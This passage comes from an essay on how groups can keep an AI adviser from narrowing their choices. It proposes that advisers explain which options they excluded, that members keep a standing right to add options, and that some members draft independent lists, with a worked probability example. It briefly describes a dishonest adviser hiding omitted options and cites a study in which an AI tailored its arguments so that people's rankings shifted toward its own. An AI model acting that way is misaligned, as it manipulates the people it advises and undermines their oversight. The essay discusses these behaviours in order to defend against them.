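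Advisers could also state which options they excluded and why. If an adviser writes that it left out taking the boats because this would be illegal, officials can disagree. Reading this also reminds them that the list is incomplete, and *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* cites evidence that prompting people to think about missing information can help. But an adviser can't explain why it excluded an option it never considered, and a dishonest adviser can leave an option out of the explanation too. Knowing about an influence doesn't always remove it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants noticed that an AI had tailored its arguments to them, but their rankings still moved towards the AI's.

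A standing right to add options doesn't depend on the adviser's honesty. It is most useful if one person can use it without the chair's approval, and if it continues after the first vote. People could abuse it by adding decoys or dozens of near-copies, but a group can merge the near-copies before voting. Leaving out a good option is usually worse than having to read a few bad ones.

The right is useful only if someone thinks of the missing option, so some members should write their own lists without consulting the adviser. Suppose 20 of the 60 people in the shared-adviser example did this, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of mentioning A. The chance that none of the 60 would mention A would fall from 50 percent to 18 percent.
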